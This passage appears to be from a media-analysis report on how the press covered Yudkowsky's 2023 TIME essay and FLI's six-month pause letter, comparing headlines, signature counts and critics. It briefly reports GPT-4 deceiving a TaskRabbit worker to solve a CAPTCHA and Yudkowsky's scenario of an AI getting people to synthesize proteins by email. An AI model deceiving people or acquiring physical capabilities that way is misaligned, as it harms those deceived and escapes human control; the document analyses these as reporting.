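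More interviews followed the essay. Lex Fridman, who hosts a popular podcast on science and technology, released a long conversation with Yudkowsky on 30 March, the day of the briefing. Yudkowsky gave a TED talk in April. He also appeared on *Hold These Truths*, the podcast of Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas, before TIME's profile came out. TIME reported that he had become slightly more optimistic and now put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 99 per cent.

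These programmes gave Yudkowsky more time than television did, and several of the people he spoke to knew the subject well. In July he discussed the danger on SpectatorTV with Phillips, a former science adviser to the British prime minister (Phillips and Yudkowsky, 2023, *Should we fear AI?*). Phillips began by saying that talk of superintelligence can seem very abstract, and asked what Yudkowsky meant by it. The same month the computer scientist Scott Aaronson posted a podcast discussion that he, Yudkowsky and the AI critic Gary Marcus had recorded with the writer Coleman Hughes. In *Will AI Destroy Us?* (Aaronson, 2023), he suggested that Hughes may have wanted people with very different views who all accept that AI could go catastrophically wrong.

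Julia Macfarlane, who hosts a foreign-affairs podcast with Richard Dearlove, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, was harder to persuade. In One Decision's *AI Pioneer* (2023), released on 24 August, she played the clip from the briefing and said that the essay had met with "widespread derision across the media". She then asked, as a sceptical viewer would, how a program on a server could physically kill anyone.

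Yudkowsky replied that early humans had no rockets either, and that intelligence lets you acquire what you don't start with. Pressed for details, he said that bacteria are already tiny factories that copy themselves, and that an AI might improve on them by getting people to make proteins from DNA sequences sent by email. He then talked about bacteria as strong as diamond, and the conversation stalled over whether this was still a mainstream discussion. This part of his on-air case is weak, because arguing that such a thing is physically possible doesn't show that an AI would manage it quickly, or without anyone noticing.

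He was clearer about enforcement than he had been in the essay. In the good outcome he described, the leaders of the United States, Britain and China put all AI chips in supervised facilities, keep the trained models there and give every signatory equal access. If North Korea then stole a shipload of chips and built its own data centre, the signatories would destroy the data centre with a conventional strike, whatever nuclear threats North Korea made, because, he reasoned, a nuclear war would leave survivors. TIME's profile presents the airstrike as a penalty for violating the agreements, but in this example North Korea needn't have signed anything.

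Yudkowsky still thought a shutdown was the sensible choice, but he no longer expected one and also described a lesser measure. Governments could gather the chips in places "where humanity still has an off switch" and hope that a first accident would be small enough to serve as a warning. This was closer to Musk's position, though Yudkowsky wanted the arrangement to be multinational. Macfarlane read him the passage about risking a nuclear exchange and asked how legislators had responded to such ideas. "I don't think the conversation has gotten that far yet," Yudkowsky said.

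## Headlines in tabloids, trade press and online news

TIME put the shutdown in its headline, but the news sites that rewrote Yudkowsky's essay during its first two weeks led with human extinction, the bombing of data centres, or Elon Musk. He could correct an interviewer who misunderstood him, but he had no such chance with the news sites.

### What editors put first

Several outlets put the essay's extinction claim in their headlines. The Epoch Times, a conservative American newspaper, took a line from the end of the essay for Athrappully's (2023) *‘If We Go Ahead on This Everyone Will Die’ Warns AI Expert*. The Russian state broadcaster RT used similar words in *‘Everyone on Earth will die,’ top AI researcher warns* (2023), as did the cryptocurrency site The Daily Hodl in *Everyone on Earth Will Die Unless Major AI Changes Are Implemented* (2023). The conservative American blog Hot Air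 turned the claim into a question in *Does artificial intelligence doom us all?* (2023).

Other outlets led with the use of force. The technology site Futurism had the bluntest headline, *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers*. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity, reprinted it. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication for people who build and run data centres, also put the airstrike in its headline, and AI Magazine ran *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed*. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* focused on the nuclear risk. Solana's *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, published in Pirate Wires, his publication on technology and politics, ridiculed the whole idea.

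Business Insider's *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology* (2023) and Dunn's *Shut it all down* (2023), on the data-centre site Baxtel, stayed closer to TIME and led with the ban. *AI Expert Warns Musk-Signed Letter Calling For 'Pause' Isn't Enough*, on the entertainment site Comic Sands, led with Yudkowsky's disagreement with Musk.

The table's last column shows whether readers learned that Yudkowsky wanted an international agreement and the use of force against any country that stayed outside it. A dash marks an item whose exact date is uncertain.

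| Outlet | Date in 2023 | Headline | Led by | Force tied to an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot Air | 30 March | "Does artificial intelligence doom us all?" | Extinction claim | Yes |
| Epoch Times, Athrappully | By 1 April | "'If We Go Ahead on This Everyone Will Die' Warns AI Expert …" | Extinction claim | No mention of force |
| RT | 1 April | "'Everyone on Earth will die,' top AI researcher warns" | Extinction claim | Yes |
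| The Daily Hodl | 5 April | "Everyone on Earth Will Die Unless Major AI Changes Are Implemented …" | Extinction claim | No mention of force |
| Futurism | – | "Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers to Stop Rise of AI" | Enforcement sentence | Only in part |
| DatacenterDynamics | Week of 29 March | A headline on the airstrike proposal | Enforcement sentence | Yes |
| AI Magazine | – | "Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed: AI researcher" | Enforcement sentence | Yes |
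| Vice | – | "AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI" | Enforcement (nuclear risk) | Yes |
| Pirate Wires, Solana | About 4 April | "Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)" | Enforcement sentence | No |
| Business Insider | 31 March | "… we should 'shut it all down,' and issue an 'indefinite and worldwide' ban" | Worldwide ban | Only in part |
| Baxtel, Dunn | 11 April | "'Shut it all down': Machine learning researcher … sounds alarm on AI evolution" | Worldwide ban | Yes |
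| Comic Sands | – | "AI Expert Warns Musk-Signed Letter … Isn't Enough: 'Everyone On Earth Will Die'" | Disagreement with Musk | No mention of force |

Five of the twelve led with enforcement, four with extinction, two with the ban and one with Musk. Six outlets reported both the agreement and the force. Business Insider and Futurism quoted the phrase "a country outside the agreement" although they had not mentioned any agreement. Solana left out the agreement, and the other three left out force. None of the eleven headlines quoted here mentions an agreement between countries, although Business Insider's "worldwide" comes close.

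These twelve items are too few to show how the press at large treated the essay, and they mix trade sites, opinion pieces and web news. Some of the writers also seem to have worked from one another's stories, so the headlines weren't all chosen independently.

### How an airstrike on a condition became "bombing data centers"

Yudkowsky writes that if "intelligence says that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster", governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Futurism's headline, "Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers to Stop Rise of AI", left out the condition.

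Most importantly, the headline leaves out the condition. Yudkowsky wants governments to be ready to bomb if a particular thing happens, but the headline presents bombing as what he wants done. If every country joined the agreement, or if those outside it believed the threat, nobody would bomb anything.

The headline also widens the target from one "rogue" data centre to data centres in general. Yudkowsky wanted governments to order all the large GPU clusters shut, including the American ones, but a reader who saw only the headline might think he wanted air raids on buildings in Virginia. The headline presents bombing as the way to stop the rise of AI, whereas the essay proposes airstrikes to enforce a ban that would stop it.

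Some of this is the compression any headline needs. "Bombing" is a fair word for destroying something from the air, and a demand that governments be willing to do it was striking to find in TIME. But adding "rogue" would have made the headline only one word longer.

Futurism's article was fuller, but its writer made two edits that weakened the link between the airstrike and the agreement. The writer quoted the demands to shut down the clusters and lower the limit on computing power, then skipped the next two sentences, in which Yudkowsky asks for immediate multinational agreements and the tracking of every GPU sold. As a result, "the agreement" appears without explanation. The writer also split the enforcement sentence at its semicolon, which made the part about the airstrike a separate command beginning "Be willing".

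Futurism added the words "militantly" and "by any means necessary", which Yudkowsky did not use. The second follows a quotation of "just shut it all down". Yudkowsky used that phrase in the essay to make a much milder point, that he would drop his possible exception for AI used in biology if it complicated matters.

The line under the headline asked, "Won't that just make enemies of AI?" The strike is supposed to happen before anybody has trained a dangerous system at the site, so there would be no such AI to antagonize, though the line may only be a joke. The article ends quite kindly, with the suggestion that someone who has spent so long on the subject may deserve a hearing.

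### Copies of copies

The story lost more detail as other sites republished it. The Lifeboat Foundation reprinted Futurism's headline with only the first three paragraphs, which end before the article mentions the airstrike. Its readers learned that an expert wanted to bomb data centres and that he had not signed the letter, but not how the two were connected.

On the website of Beppe Grillo, the Italian comedian and politician, Riccio called the bombing a "shock" proposal and wrote that Yudkowsky considered it the *only* way to stop AI. Riccio was probably working from Futurism's article, since he also introduced Yudkowsky as a machine learning researcher who had been giving warnings for two decades, and named the same three signatories. If so, Futurism turned Yudkowsky's readiness to bomb under one condition into a call for bombing, and Riccio then presented bombing as the only remedy.

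Dunn seems to have used Futurism as well, since "by any means necessary" follows the same quotation in the Baxtel story. But Dunn also quoted the sentence about multinational agreements, which Futurism had cut, so must also have used the essay or a fuller report of it.

Solana quoted the essay's passage on nuclear risk at length, but his summary has Yudkowsky asking governments to "airstrike any country" that tries to build new GPU clusters, whereas in the essay they would strike a data centre. Solana also described the choice as one between a higher risk of nuclear war and "the release of OpenAI's latest chatbot", but OpenAI had already released GPT-4, and Yudkowsky feared its successors. These changes supported Solana's argument that the essay was a call for violence, which soon became a separate dispute.

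By 7 April the idea of bombing had become a kind of shorthand. *AI Doomsday For People Who Don’t Wear Fedoras* (2023), Every's long explainer for newcomers, was subtitled "Should we bomb the GPU clusters? A primer." The editors apparently expected readers to have heard the idea already.

### Vice and nuclear war

Vice ran its story with a picture of the fireball from the first atomic test. Its headline compared nuclear war with "developing advanced AI". Yudkowsky had asked governments to make preventing extinction by AI "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", which compares nuclear war with extinction. The headline is closer to the essay than it looks, because he thinks that developing advanced AI under present conditions would probably lead to extinction.

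Vice described Yudkowsky's policy less accurately, saying he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke" countries that carried on with the research. Like Fox, Vice confused using nuclear weapons with accepting a risk that someone else will use them. RT also quoted the line about priorities, but stopped before Yudkowsky's explanation that allied nuclear countries should be willing to run "some risk" of a nuclear exchange. A reader without that explanation could more easily make Vice's mistake.

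Vice also assumed that the United States and China were the countries most likely to bomb each other's data centres, but Yudkowsky hoped both would join the agreement. Vice's scenario would still be possible if China refused, and its writer was right to ask what would happen then. But the article described this failure of the plan as if it were what Yudkowsky proposed.

### How the extinction claim lost its remedy

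The Daily Hodl's headline did not mention force. It read "Everyone on Earth Will Die Unless Major AI Changes Are Implemented" and credited an unnamed expert. Yudkowsky had written that "the most likely result" of building a superhumanly smart AI, under anything like current conditions, is that everyone dies.

The headline replaces "most likely" with "will". It also changes the condition from somebody building a superhuman AI to nobody making changes, much as Doocy's question at the White House did.

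The biggest change is to the remedy. "Major AI changes" could mean stricter testing, better software or a new regulator, all of which allow companies to go on training larger models. The article doesn't clear this up. Its writer reports that Yudkowsky found the letter inadequate, but then describes him as saying that developers should stop at once and work out how to make the technology safe, which is roughly what FLI had asked for in the letter he refused to sign. The article omits that he wanted the halt to be worldwide and indefinite.

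The writer quoted the extinction sentence in full, with its condition, so a careful reader could correct the headline on that point. But nothing in the article would help them correct the description of the remedy.

Athrappully's report in the Epoch Times was more accurate. He wrote that Yudkowsky wanted governments and militaries to end large training runs indefinitely and to shut down the big computer farms. But he treated a possible exception for biology as a rule that AI should work only on biological problems. He also wrote in a subheading that AI "Will Demand Rights", which Yudkowsky had not predicted. Yudkowsky had recalled an old rule of thumb that people should stop if a fluent AI said it was self-aware and demanded rights.

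The financial blog ZeroHedge republished the story, and a personal blog copied it from there on 4 April as Athrappully's *'If We Go Ahead On This, Everyone Will Die' Warns AI Authority* (2023). The headline mentions an "absolute shutdown", but the copy ends before the passage on training runs and computer farms, so readers do not learn what Yudkowsky wanted to shut down.

Like Doocy in his question, several writers also gave self-awareness a larger part than it has in the essay. Athrappully wrote that an AI would stop caring about people "once self-aware", and Hot Air described AGI as something like ChatGPT with self-awareness added. Yudkowsky does say that developers who can't tell whether a system is self-aware don't know what they are doing and should stop, but his argument that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on self-awareness.

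Hot Air gave the fullest account of any outlet that led with extinction, mainly because its writer quoted long stretches of the essay, including the whole passage on enforcement. The writer at first thought Yudkowsky seemed insane, then decided that he couldn't dismiss the danger out of hand. He did dismiss the plan for a worldwide halt ("Aint. Gonna. Happen."), since governments had failed to stop even gain-of-function research.

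### The trade press

DatacenterDynamics gave a more complete account of the policy than most outlets. Its article opens with the limit on computing power and the tracking of GPU sales, then covers rogue data centres, and later quotes the passage on agreements and airstrikes in full. This detail suits its readers, who buy GPUs and run the data centres that Yudkowsky wanted to close.

The article contains one clear error. The writer says Yudkowsky criticised OpenAI for keeping the internal workings of its systems secret. He actually wrote something more worrying, that nobody knows how to decode what goes on inside these systems, which would still be true if OpenAI published everything it had.

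AI Magazine has the same error. One of its sentences about OpenAI's alignment plan matches one in DatacenterDynamics word for word, and it lists the same three signatories of the letter in the same order. The writer almost certainly had the DatacenterDynamics article open, so the two stories shouldn't count as independent readings of the essay.

To explain why someone might destroy a data centre, AI Magazine's writer added that data centres act as an AI's "digital neurological cortices", so destroying the AI would mean destroying the buildings. This implies that the strike is aimed at a machine that already exists and has turned dangerous, and a reader could easily take "rogue" in the headline the same way. In the essay, "rogue" refers to a data centre that a country builds in defiance of the ban. Further down, the article also lists the multinational agreements and describes the airstrikes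 as a way to enforce them.

### When the headline stayed the same

Editors could also change the story while keeping the headline. On the evening of 29 March, the technology discussion site Slashdot quoted several paragraphs of Yudkowsky's article under TIME's title. The excerpt covers why safety might take thirty years and why there would be no second attempt, but ends before he sets out the terms of the shutdown.

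Slashdot's users left 352 comments. Several objected that a country that banned AI would only hold itself back while others carried on, and one compared the idea to imperial China giving up exploration. Yudkowsky shared that worry, which is why he proposed a worldwide ban rather than a national one. Slashdot linked to his essay, but the excerpt it posted didn't show that the essay addressed this objection.

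Bhaimiya's Business Insider article had an accurate headline but got some details wrong. She wrote that AI "does not care for us", although Yudkowsky was describing what a future system would probably be like. According to the photo caption, everyone would die "if AI development isn't shut down", which omits that his warning was about a superhuman machine. She also reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said Yudkowsky deserved the Nobel Peace Prize. In the tweet, which DatacenterDynamics quoted, Altman said only that it was "possible at some point he will deserve" one.

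### The tabloids

There is no sign that the Daily Mail, the New York Post, the Daily Star or The Sun covered the essay in these weeks, though it seems ideal for tabloids. Any of the four may still have run a story, because tabloid websites publish a huge number of short items and search indexes miss many of them. It isn't clear whether the Mirror covered it. The Epoch Times certainly did, under a headline that would have suited any of the other papers.

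### Why these lines and not others

No editor at the twelve outlets is on record about these choices, so the reasons have to be inferred from the stories.

Musk's name probably helped. Ten of the twelve items mention him in the text, but only Comic Sands put him in the headline, next to photographs of him and Yudkowsky. The letter was already news, and the essay gave editors a second story on the same subject. The essay's objection to the letter was also unexpected, since most people who disagreed with the letter thought it was alarmist.

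The essay also contains short sentences that make sense on their own. Eight of the twelve outlets quoted the line that "literally everyone on Earth will die", which readers can understand without knowing about GPUs or training runs. The airstrike is nearly as easy to understand. The proposed limit on computing power, which regulators would lower as algorithms improve, takes a paragraph to explain, and no outlet put it in a headline. Comic Sands quoted the limit but ended the quotation just before the agreements and the airstrike.

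Niall Ferguson opened his 9 April column by quoting the extinction claim, then came close to admitting why when he asked his readers, "Do I have your attention now?"

The third likely reason is that the story took little work to produce. None of the twelve outlets quoted anything Yudkowsky had told it for the story. The writers had a finished essay in a famous magazine, and they could find the background online in Bloomberg's description of Yudkowsky as a "doomer", Altman's tweet, a podcast and an old Reddit post. A writer could turn this into an article in about an hour.

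News outlets might have caught some of the errors by interviewing Yudkowsky, though that would have taken more work. He was talking to podcasters that week, and by 31 March he was explaining on Twitter that he had never proposed nuclear strikes.

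## How the six-month letter was received, and how the essay compares

The letter had already been in the news for most of a day when the outlets rewrote Yudkowsky's essay. TIME had reported on the letter at 12:01 a.m. Eastern time on 29 March, eighteen hours before it put his essay online. *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) quoted statements that two signatories had given TIME, so Perrigo had probably seen the letter before it became public. FLI had sent it out under embargo, meaning that recipients agreed not to publish it before a set time. On 31 March, FLI admitted that somebody had shared the letter on social media too soon, which confirmed the forum commenter's suspicion of a broken embargo.

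### The first day's headlines

Most editors focused on Musk. Reuters distributed *Musk, experts urge pause on AI systems, citing 'risks to society'* (Narayan, Hu and Coulter, 2023) for other papers to reprint, and CNN ran *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause* (Kelly, 2023). Musk is also in the headlines of TIME's and Fortune's reports, Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023) and BBC News' *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training*.

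The exceptions were *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023) from DW, Germany's international broadcaster, NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023), and Hendrix's *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (2023) on Tech Policy Press. Only Fortune named Wozniak in its headline. The New York Times, the Washington Post and NBC also covered the letter.

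All nine headlines about the letter included its request, worded as a pause, a halt, a ban or pumping the brakes. Of the twelve outlets that rewrote the essay, only two led with the ban. Headlines about the essay usually reported what Yudkowsky feared or what he was prepared to bomb. A six-month pause is easier to fit into a headline than his treaty, and with Musk's name to use, editors had less need of the letter's frightening parts.

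The articles underneath were mostly sober. The BBC's reporters quoted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the letter. He listed disinformation, lost jobs and plagiarism before a "more general threat to human control over our civilization". They also quoted Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, who thought the letter was about the wrong risks. The reporters introduced the letter's question about nonhuman minds, the part closest to Yudkowsky's argument, with the words "More speculatively", so they seem to have trusted that part least.

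Signatories and their colleagues also spoke on air. *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists four broadcast interviews with the centre's researchers, three of them on BBC programmes. According to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, Bengio and Tegmark spoke at a press conference on the Wednesday. Bengio said governments and other oversight bodies needed the six months to learn how to audit AI systems and check that they were safe. Tegmark said the worst case was that people would gradually lose control of civilization, but that the current risk was losing it to "unelected people in tech companies".

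### False signatures

Anyone could sign the letter on FLI's website, and at first FLI showed names before checking them. Perrigo noticed on the first night that Sam Altman's name had appeared on the list and then vanished, and TIME warned readers that it could not confirm every signature. Hendrix reported that FLI had also removed a false entry for Bill Gates. When he published, the list still included John Wick, the Keanu Reeves character, as a massage therapist at The Continental.

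Vice reported two more false signatures, those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun. Nobody is likely to have believed that the president of China had signed, though his support would have answered the objection that China would never cooperate. LeCun's name was more damaging because his support was plausible and would have mattered. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and had shared the Turing Award with Bengio. He said on Twitter that he had not signed and did not agree with the letter.

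The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) blamed the letter's early leak for the false signatures. The institute said that people had added names "incorrectly and maliciously" before it was ready to publish widely, that it had since improved the process, and that every signatory at the top of the list was genuine. The leak explains when the false names were added, but checking each name before listing it would have prevented the problem anyway.

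Some of the real signatories also caused embarrassment by publicly qualifying their support for the letter. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, tweeted that he didn't think the six-month pause it called for was "the best idea". Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist, told Reuters that the letter wasn't perfect but that its spirit was right. FLI replied that signatories did not have to agree with it on everything.

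### How many people signed

The published counts run from about 1,000 to more than 50,000, and they don't rise steadily. Most come from news reports, including Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, published on Friday 31 March. Two come from FLI, which wrote the letter. One is the total on its own page, and the other is in Aguirre's (2024) anniversary article, *The Pause Letter*. Another count comes from DAIR (2023), a research institute whose founder had criticised the letter.

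| Date | Signatures | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | More than 1,000 | Perrigo, Narayan and colleagues, Axios, Hendrix |
| 29 March 2023 | More than 1,100 | Kahn |
| 31 March 2023 | More than 1,800 | Reuters |
| 31 March 2023 | More than 2,000 | DAIR |
| Probably the first week | More than 30,000 | Vice |
| Mid-April 2023 | Over 1,000 | Fox News |
| June 2023 or later | Over 50,000 | Two researchers who interviewed signatories |
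| 22 March 2024 | More than 30,000 | Aguirre |
| 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute |

The counts of about 2,000 and 30,000, reported within a single week, probably measure different things. Vice reported that FLI had stopped adding signatures to the public list while it checked each one, and thezvi's blog post *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* also mentioned a backlog. Reuters and DAIR were probably counting the names on display, while Vice was counting everyone who had filled in the form. The 50,000 figure probably includes entries that FLI later rejected or never confirmed, since FLI's own total was still under 32,000 years afterwards.

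Fox's "over 1,000" in mid-April was out of date. FLI's FAQs, dated 31 March, list over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, too many to be consistent with Reuters' total for the same day. FLI may have raised those numbers later, since it describes the page as a live document, or it may have counted people who were still in the queue.

The letter had about a thousand public signatures on its first day and roughly twice as many by the end of the week, and tens of thousands of people tried to sign. Whatever the exact figure, it had far more support than most open letters about computer science get. It is harder to judge from the signatures how much support there was for a pause.

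### The researchers it cited

FLI's letter opened by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research", and cited twelve works in a footnote. The first is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the costs and biases of large language models. Google fired Gebru, who had helped lead its work on AI ethics, partly over that paper.

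Bender objected on the first day. She wrote that the risks in their paper had "never been about 'too powerful AI'" but about powerful people and companies, the reproduction of oppression, polluted information and the energy models use. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter treated questionable ideas as given and favoured FLI's supporters. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who co-wrote another of the twelve works, had argued that present-day AI could worsen threats such as climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she said.

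Tegmark answered that a citation meant only that FLI thought the cited author endorsed "that sentence", not the whole letter. That is a normal rule for citations, but it doesn't fully answer Bender and Dori-Hacohen, who were objecting to that sentence. The sentence ties the danger to human-competitive intelligence, and both had written about harms that don't depend on it. FLI could have avoided the quarrel by citing them for the simpler claim that AI poses serious risks.

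The footnote also lists books by Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and a report by Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems that seek power could cause a catastrophe. These support the sentence much better, so the complaint doesn't show that FLI had no research behind it. One of the twelve works, though, is Tegmark's own book. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was also on the list, told Reuters that he stood by the letter and that it made sense to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

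As with the essay, the story changed when other outlets repeated it. Asia Economy's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which relied on the Guardian, said that Mitchell and at least three other cited researchers opposed the halt itself. The four researchers in Reuters' report mainly objected to how the letter used their work and to its priorities. The Asia Economy article also gave 22 March, the date printed at the top of the letter, as the day FLI made it public.

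### Present harms, and other objections

On 31 March Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, published a joint statement through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. They agreed with some of FLI's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, and that unelected technology leaders should not make the decisions about AI. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned out the sensible parts, and that talk of powerful digital minds distracted people from the harms companies were already causing. They listed worker exploitation, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their systems produce.

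They also attacked FLI's longtermism, a view that gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future, as a "dangerous ideology" that ignores people whom AI is hurting now. They were dismayed by the number of computing professionals who had signed and by the "positive media coverage". That remark is useful evidence about the press because they wanted the coverage to be less favorable.

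Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* used the word "fearmongering" in its headline. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* summarised the statement for gamers and added jokes about a nanobot apocalypse in the year 5402.

Narayanan made a related argument on Twitter. He expected that existing models people were connecting to the internet would make mistakes that cost someone money or injured them. He thought exaggerated fears would lead companies to lock their models down, which would make such problems harder to fix. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution said the letter's hypotheticals weren't grounded in what large models do, though he strongly supported its call for outside audits.

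Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, liked the idea of a pause but criticized the letter. He told Hendrix that a pause should cover systems already in use, come with a plan for what happens next, and acknowledge the safeguards that others had already proposed. In his view, the letter did none of this. He had helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Jean-Pierre cited the next afternoon as part of the administration's answer to the letter.

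The critics were not entirely fair to FLI, whose letter does raise propaganda, automation and liability for harm. Bender said she was glad of the question about propaganda but called the ones after it "unhinged AI hype". Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger. FLI drew both complaints because it had put the two kinds of worry into one document. thezvi was sure this was deliberate, since a pause could lay the groundwork for dealing with either, but still wished FLI had kept them apart.

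Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher who runs an AI company, opposed the pause for different reasons. He called it "a terrible idea" because AI was already helping people in education, healthcare and food. He also said there was no realistic way to carry it out without government enforcement, and he thought governments had no business halting technologies they didn't understand. Yudkowsky would agree that a pause needs enforcement, but he regards that as a reason to bring governments in.

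Some critics suspected that Musk had signed the letter to slow down a competitor. He had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, and PC Gamer reported that his foundation gave FLI more than €3.5 million in 2021, its largest listed donation. Tegmark called the suspicion "quite hilarious" and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter. FLI said its own staff had written it with advice from Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. There is no evidence against this account. But the Associated Press found in April that Musk had formed his own AI company earlier in the month the letter was published, so the suspicion was more reasonable than Tegmark suggested.

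### How the labs and FLI answered

No OpenAI employee had signed when TIME published its first report, and the company did not comment that day. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers, told Kahn that it was "helpful" for people to debate different approaches to safety, but didn't say whether it would pause.

Altman replied about two weeks later, on Thursday 13 April, speaking by video at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He said he agreed with parts of the letter's "thrust". According to Fox News, he said his team had spent more than six months studying the safety of GPT-4 after training it and before releasing it. He favoured caution and more rigorous safety work, but did not think the letter was "the optimal way to address it".

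Altman's six months were a delay in releasing a model that OpenAI had already trained, while FLI wanted labs to delay training the next one. The distinction matters if, like Yudkowsky, you think a sufficiently capable system could be dangerous before anyone releases it. FLI had quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before starting to train future systems, and had added, "That point is now." Altman didn't address that in his reported answer.

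FLI's FAQs are more thorough. FLI answered the charge of hype by saying that many leading scientists think human-level AI is achievable, though it conceded that both it and those scientists might be wrong. It also gave examples of current problems. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model built to find drugs could design biochemical weapons, and GPT-4 had tricked a TaskRabbit worker into solving a CAPTCHA. FLI added that working on present harms did not compete with working on future ones, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and other measures.

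FLI admitted that the governance work would "undoubtedly" take longer than six months. It hoped a pause would help build the political will for that work, and that companies would use the time to coordinate instead of racing. It thought the labs privately wanted a pause but felt too much pressure to take one, and that a joint promise would relieve that pressure. It told people worried about China that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Because the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was vague, it suggested a limit on the computation used in a training run.

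These are decent answers, but the last two work only for a short pause. If the work takes years, either the labs resume before it is done or the pause lasts long enough for others to catch up. Yudkowsky's proposed worldwide ban is an attempt to avoid both outcomes. On 12 April FLI published policy recommendations, which partly answered the complaint that it had asked for a pause without a plan.

### Why people signed

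Two young MIT researchers later put the question to the signatories. They collected the views of 37 experts through interviews and questionnaires, and were particularly interested in people without a large public platform.

All 37 agreed that companies were developing and releasing advanced AI too quickly, in a way that could be very dangerous. Most supported the spirit of the letter, but many did not expect or advocate a pause. Many also worried less about the possible destruction of humanity than about convincing falsehoods, people becoming attached to chatbots, criminals using open models, lost jobs, and the influence of a few large companies.

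They signed to get someone's attention. Some sympathised with engineers at the big labs, whom they saw as trapped by competition, and hoped the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Others wanted to hurry regulators. Still others hoped to give the public a better idea of what AI can do, since people tended to see it as either an apocalypse or a miracle. None thought AI should be left to the market alone, but they disagreed about how much regulation was wise and had no clear plan for what should come next.

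A sample of 37 can't show what share of more than 30,000 signatories felt this way, and experts are likely to differ from people who found the form through Twitter. But Marcus had said something similar on the first day, in a blog post that NPR quoted. He disagreed with people who feared that machines would soon improve themselves beyond human control, and was more afraid of "mediocre AI" in the hands of criminals and terrorists. He, and probably many others, signed to say that somebody should slow down. The total is therefore a poor measure of support for a six-month halt, and an even worse measure of support for Yudkowsky's forecast.

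### The letter and the essay side by side

| Measure | The letter | The essay |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | More than 1,000 names on the first day, over 30,000 eventually | One author |
| Best-known names | Musk, Wozniak, Bengio, Russell | Yudkowsky |
| Request | No training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | An indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, backed by force |
| Coverage on its first day | News agencies, major papers, the BBC, and American television that night | A long excerpt on Slashdot |
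| Critics | AI researchers, including some whom FLI had cited | Mostly columnists, bloggers and news writers |
| Main objections | Hype, misused research, neglect of present harms, damage to innovation | Calls for violence, impossible to carry out |
| White House reply | A prepared policy answer | Jokes about drama, and no separate acknowledgement |

Some of these rows exaggerate the letter's advantage. TIME gave readers no way to sign the essay, so the gap between thousands of backers and one reflects how the two texts were published as much as how popular they were. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, signed the letter as a step in the right direction but preferred the essay, according to thezvi. Other signatories may have felt the same, but their signatures count only toward the letter.

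FLI's letter also had advantages in getting coverage. It had famous signatories and an embargo that gave reporters time to prepare, and it came out before the start of a working day. Yudkowsky's essay appeared in the evening and reached Fox and the White House by the next afternoon, which is fast for an opinion piece by someone most viewers had never heard of.

FLI had cited some researchers' work and made claims about their field, so they had good cause to respond to the letter. Several of them had spoken before the essay was published. None of those quoted here mentioned it, and Yudkowsky hadn't claimed their support. The essay's critics were mostly generalists who focused on the airstrike, which anyone can have an opinion about. As a result, the public debate over the letter was partly about evidence, while the debate over the essay rarely addressed Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting everyone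 to die.

The two receptions also aren't independent, which is the main obstacle to drawing lessons from the table. The essay was a reply to the letter, Doocy used it to sharpen a question about the letter, and most reports on the essay mentioned Musk's signature on the letter. Without the letter, the essay would probably have had far less coverage, if TIME had run it at all. Nobody can tell from these events how the press would have treated a demand for a worldwide shutdown on its own.

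### Whether one was taken seriously and the other mocked

Macfarlane told Yudkowsky that the media had met his essay with derision. There is a fair amount of evidence that respectable opinion laughed at the essay but listened to the letter. The BBC interviewed people about the letter as a policy question, Altman replied to it in public, and the White House had an answer ready. The reporters at the briefing laughed when Doocy brought up the essay, but not when he asked about the letter. Mediaite, Futurism and Solana all joked about the exchange or the essay.

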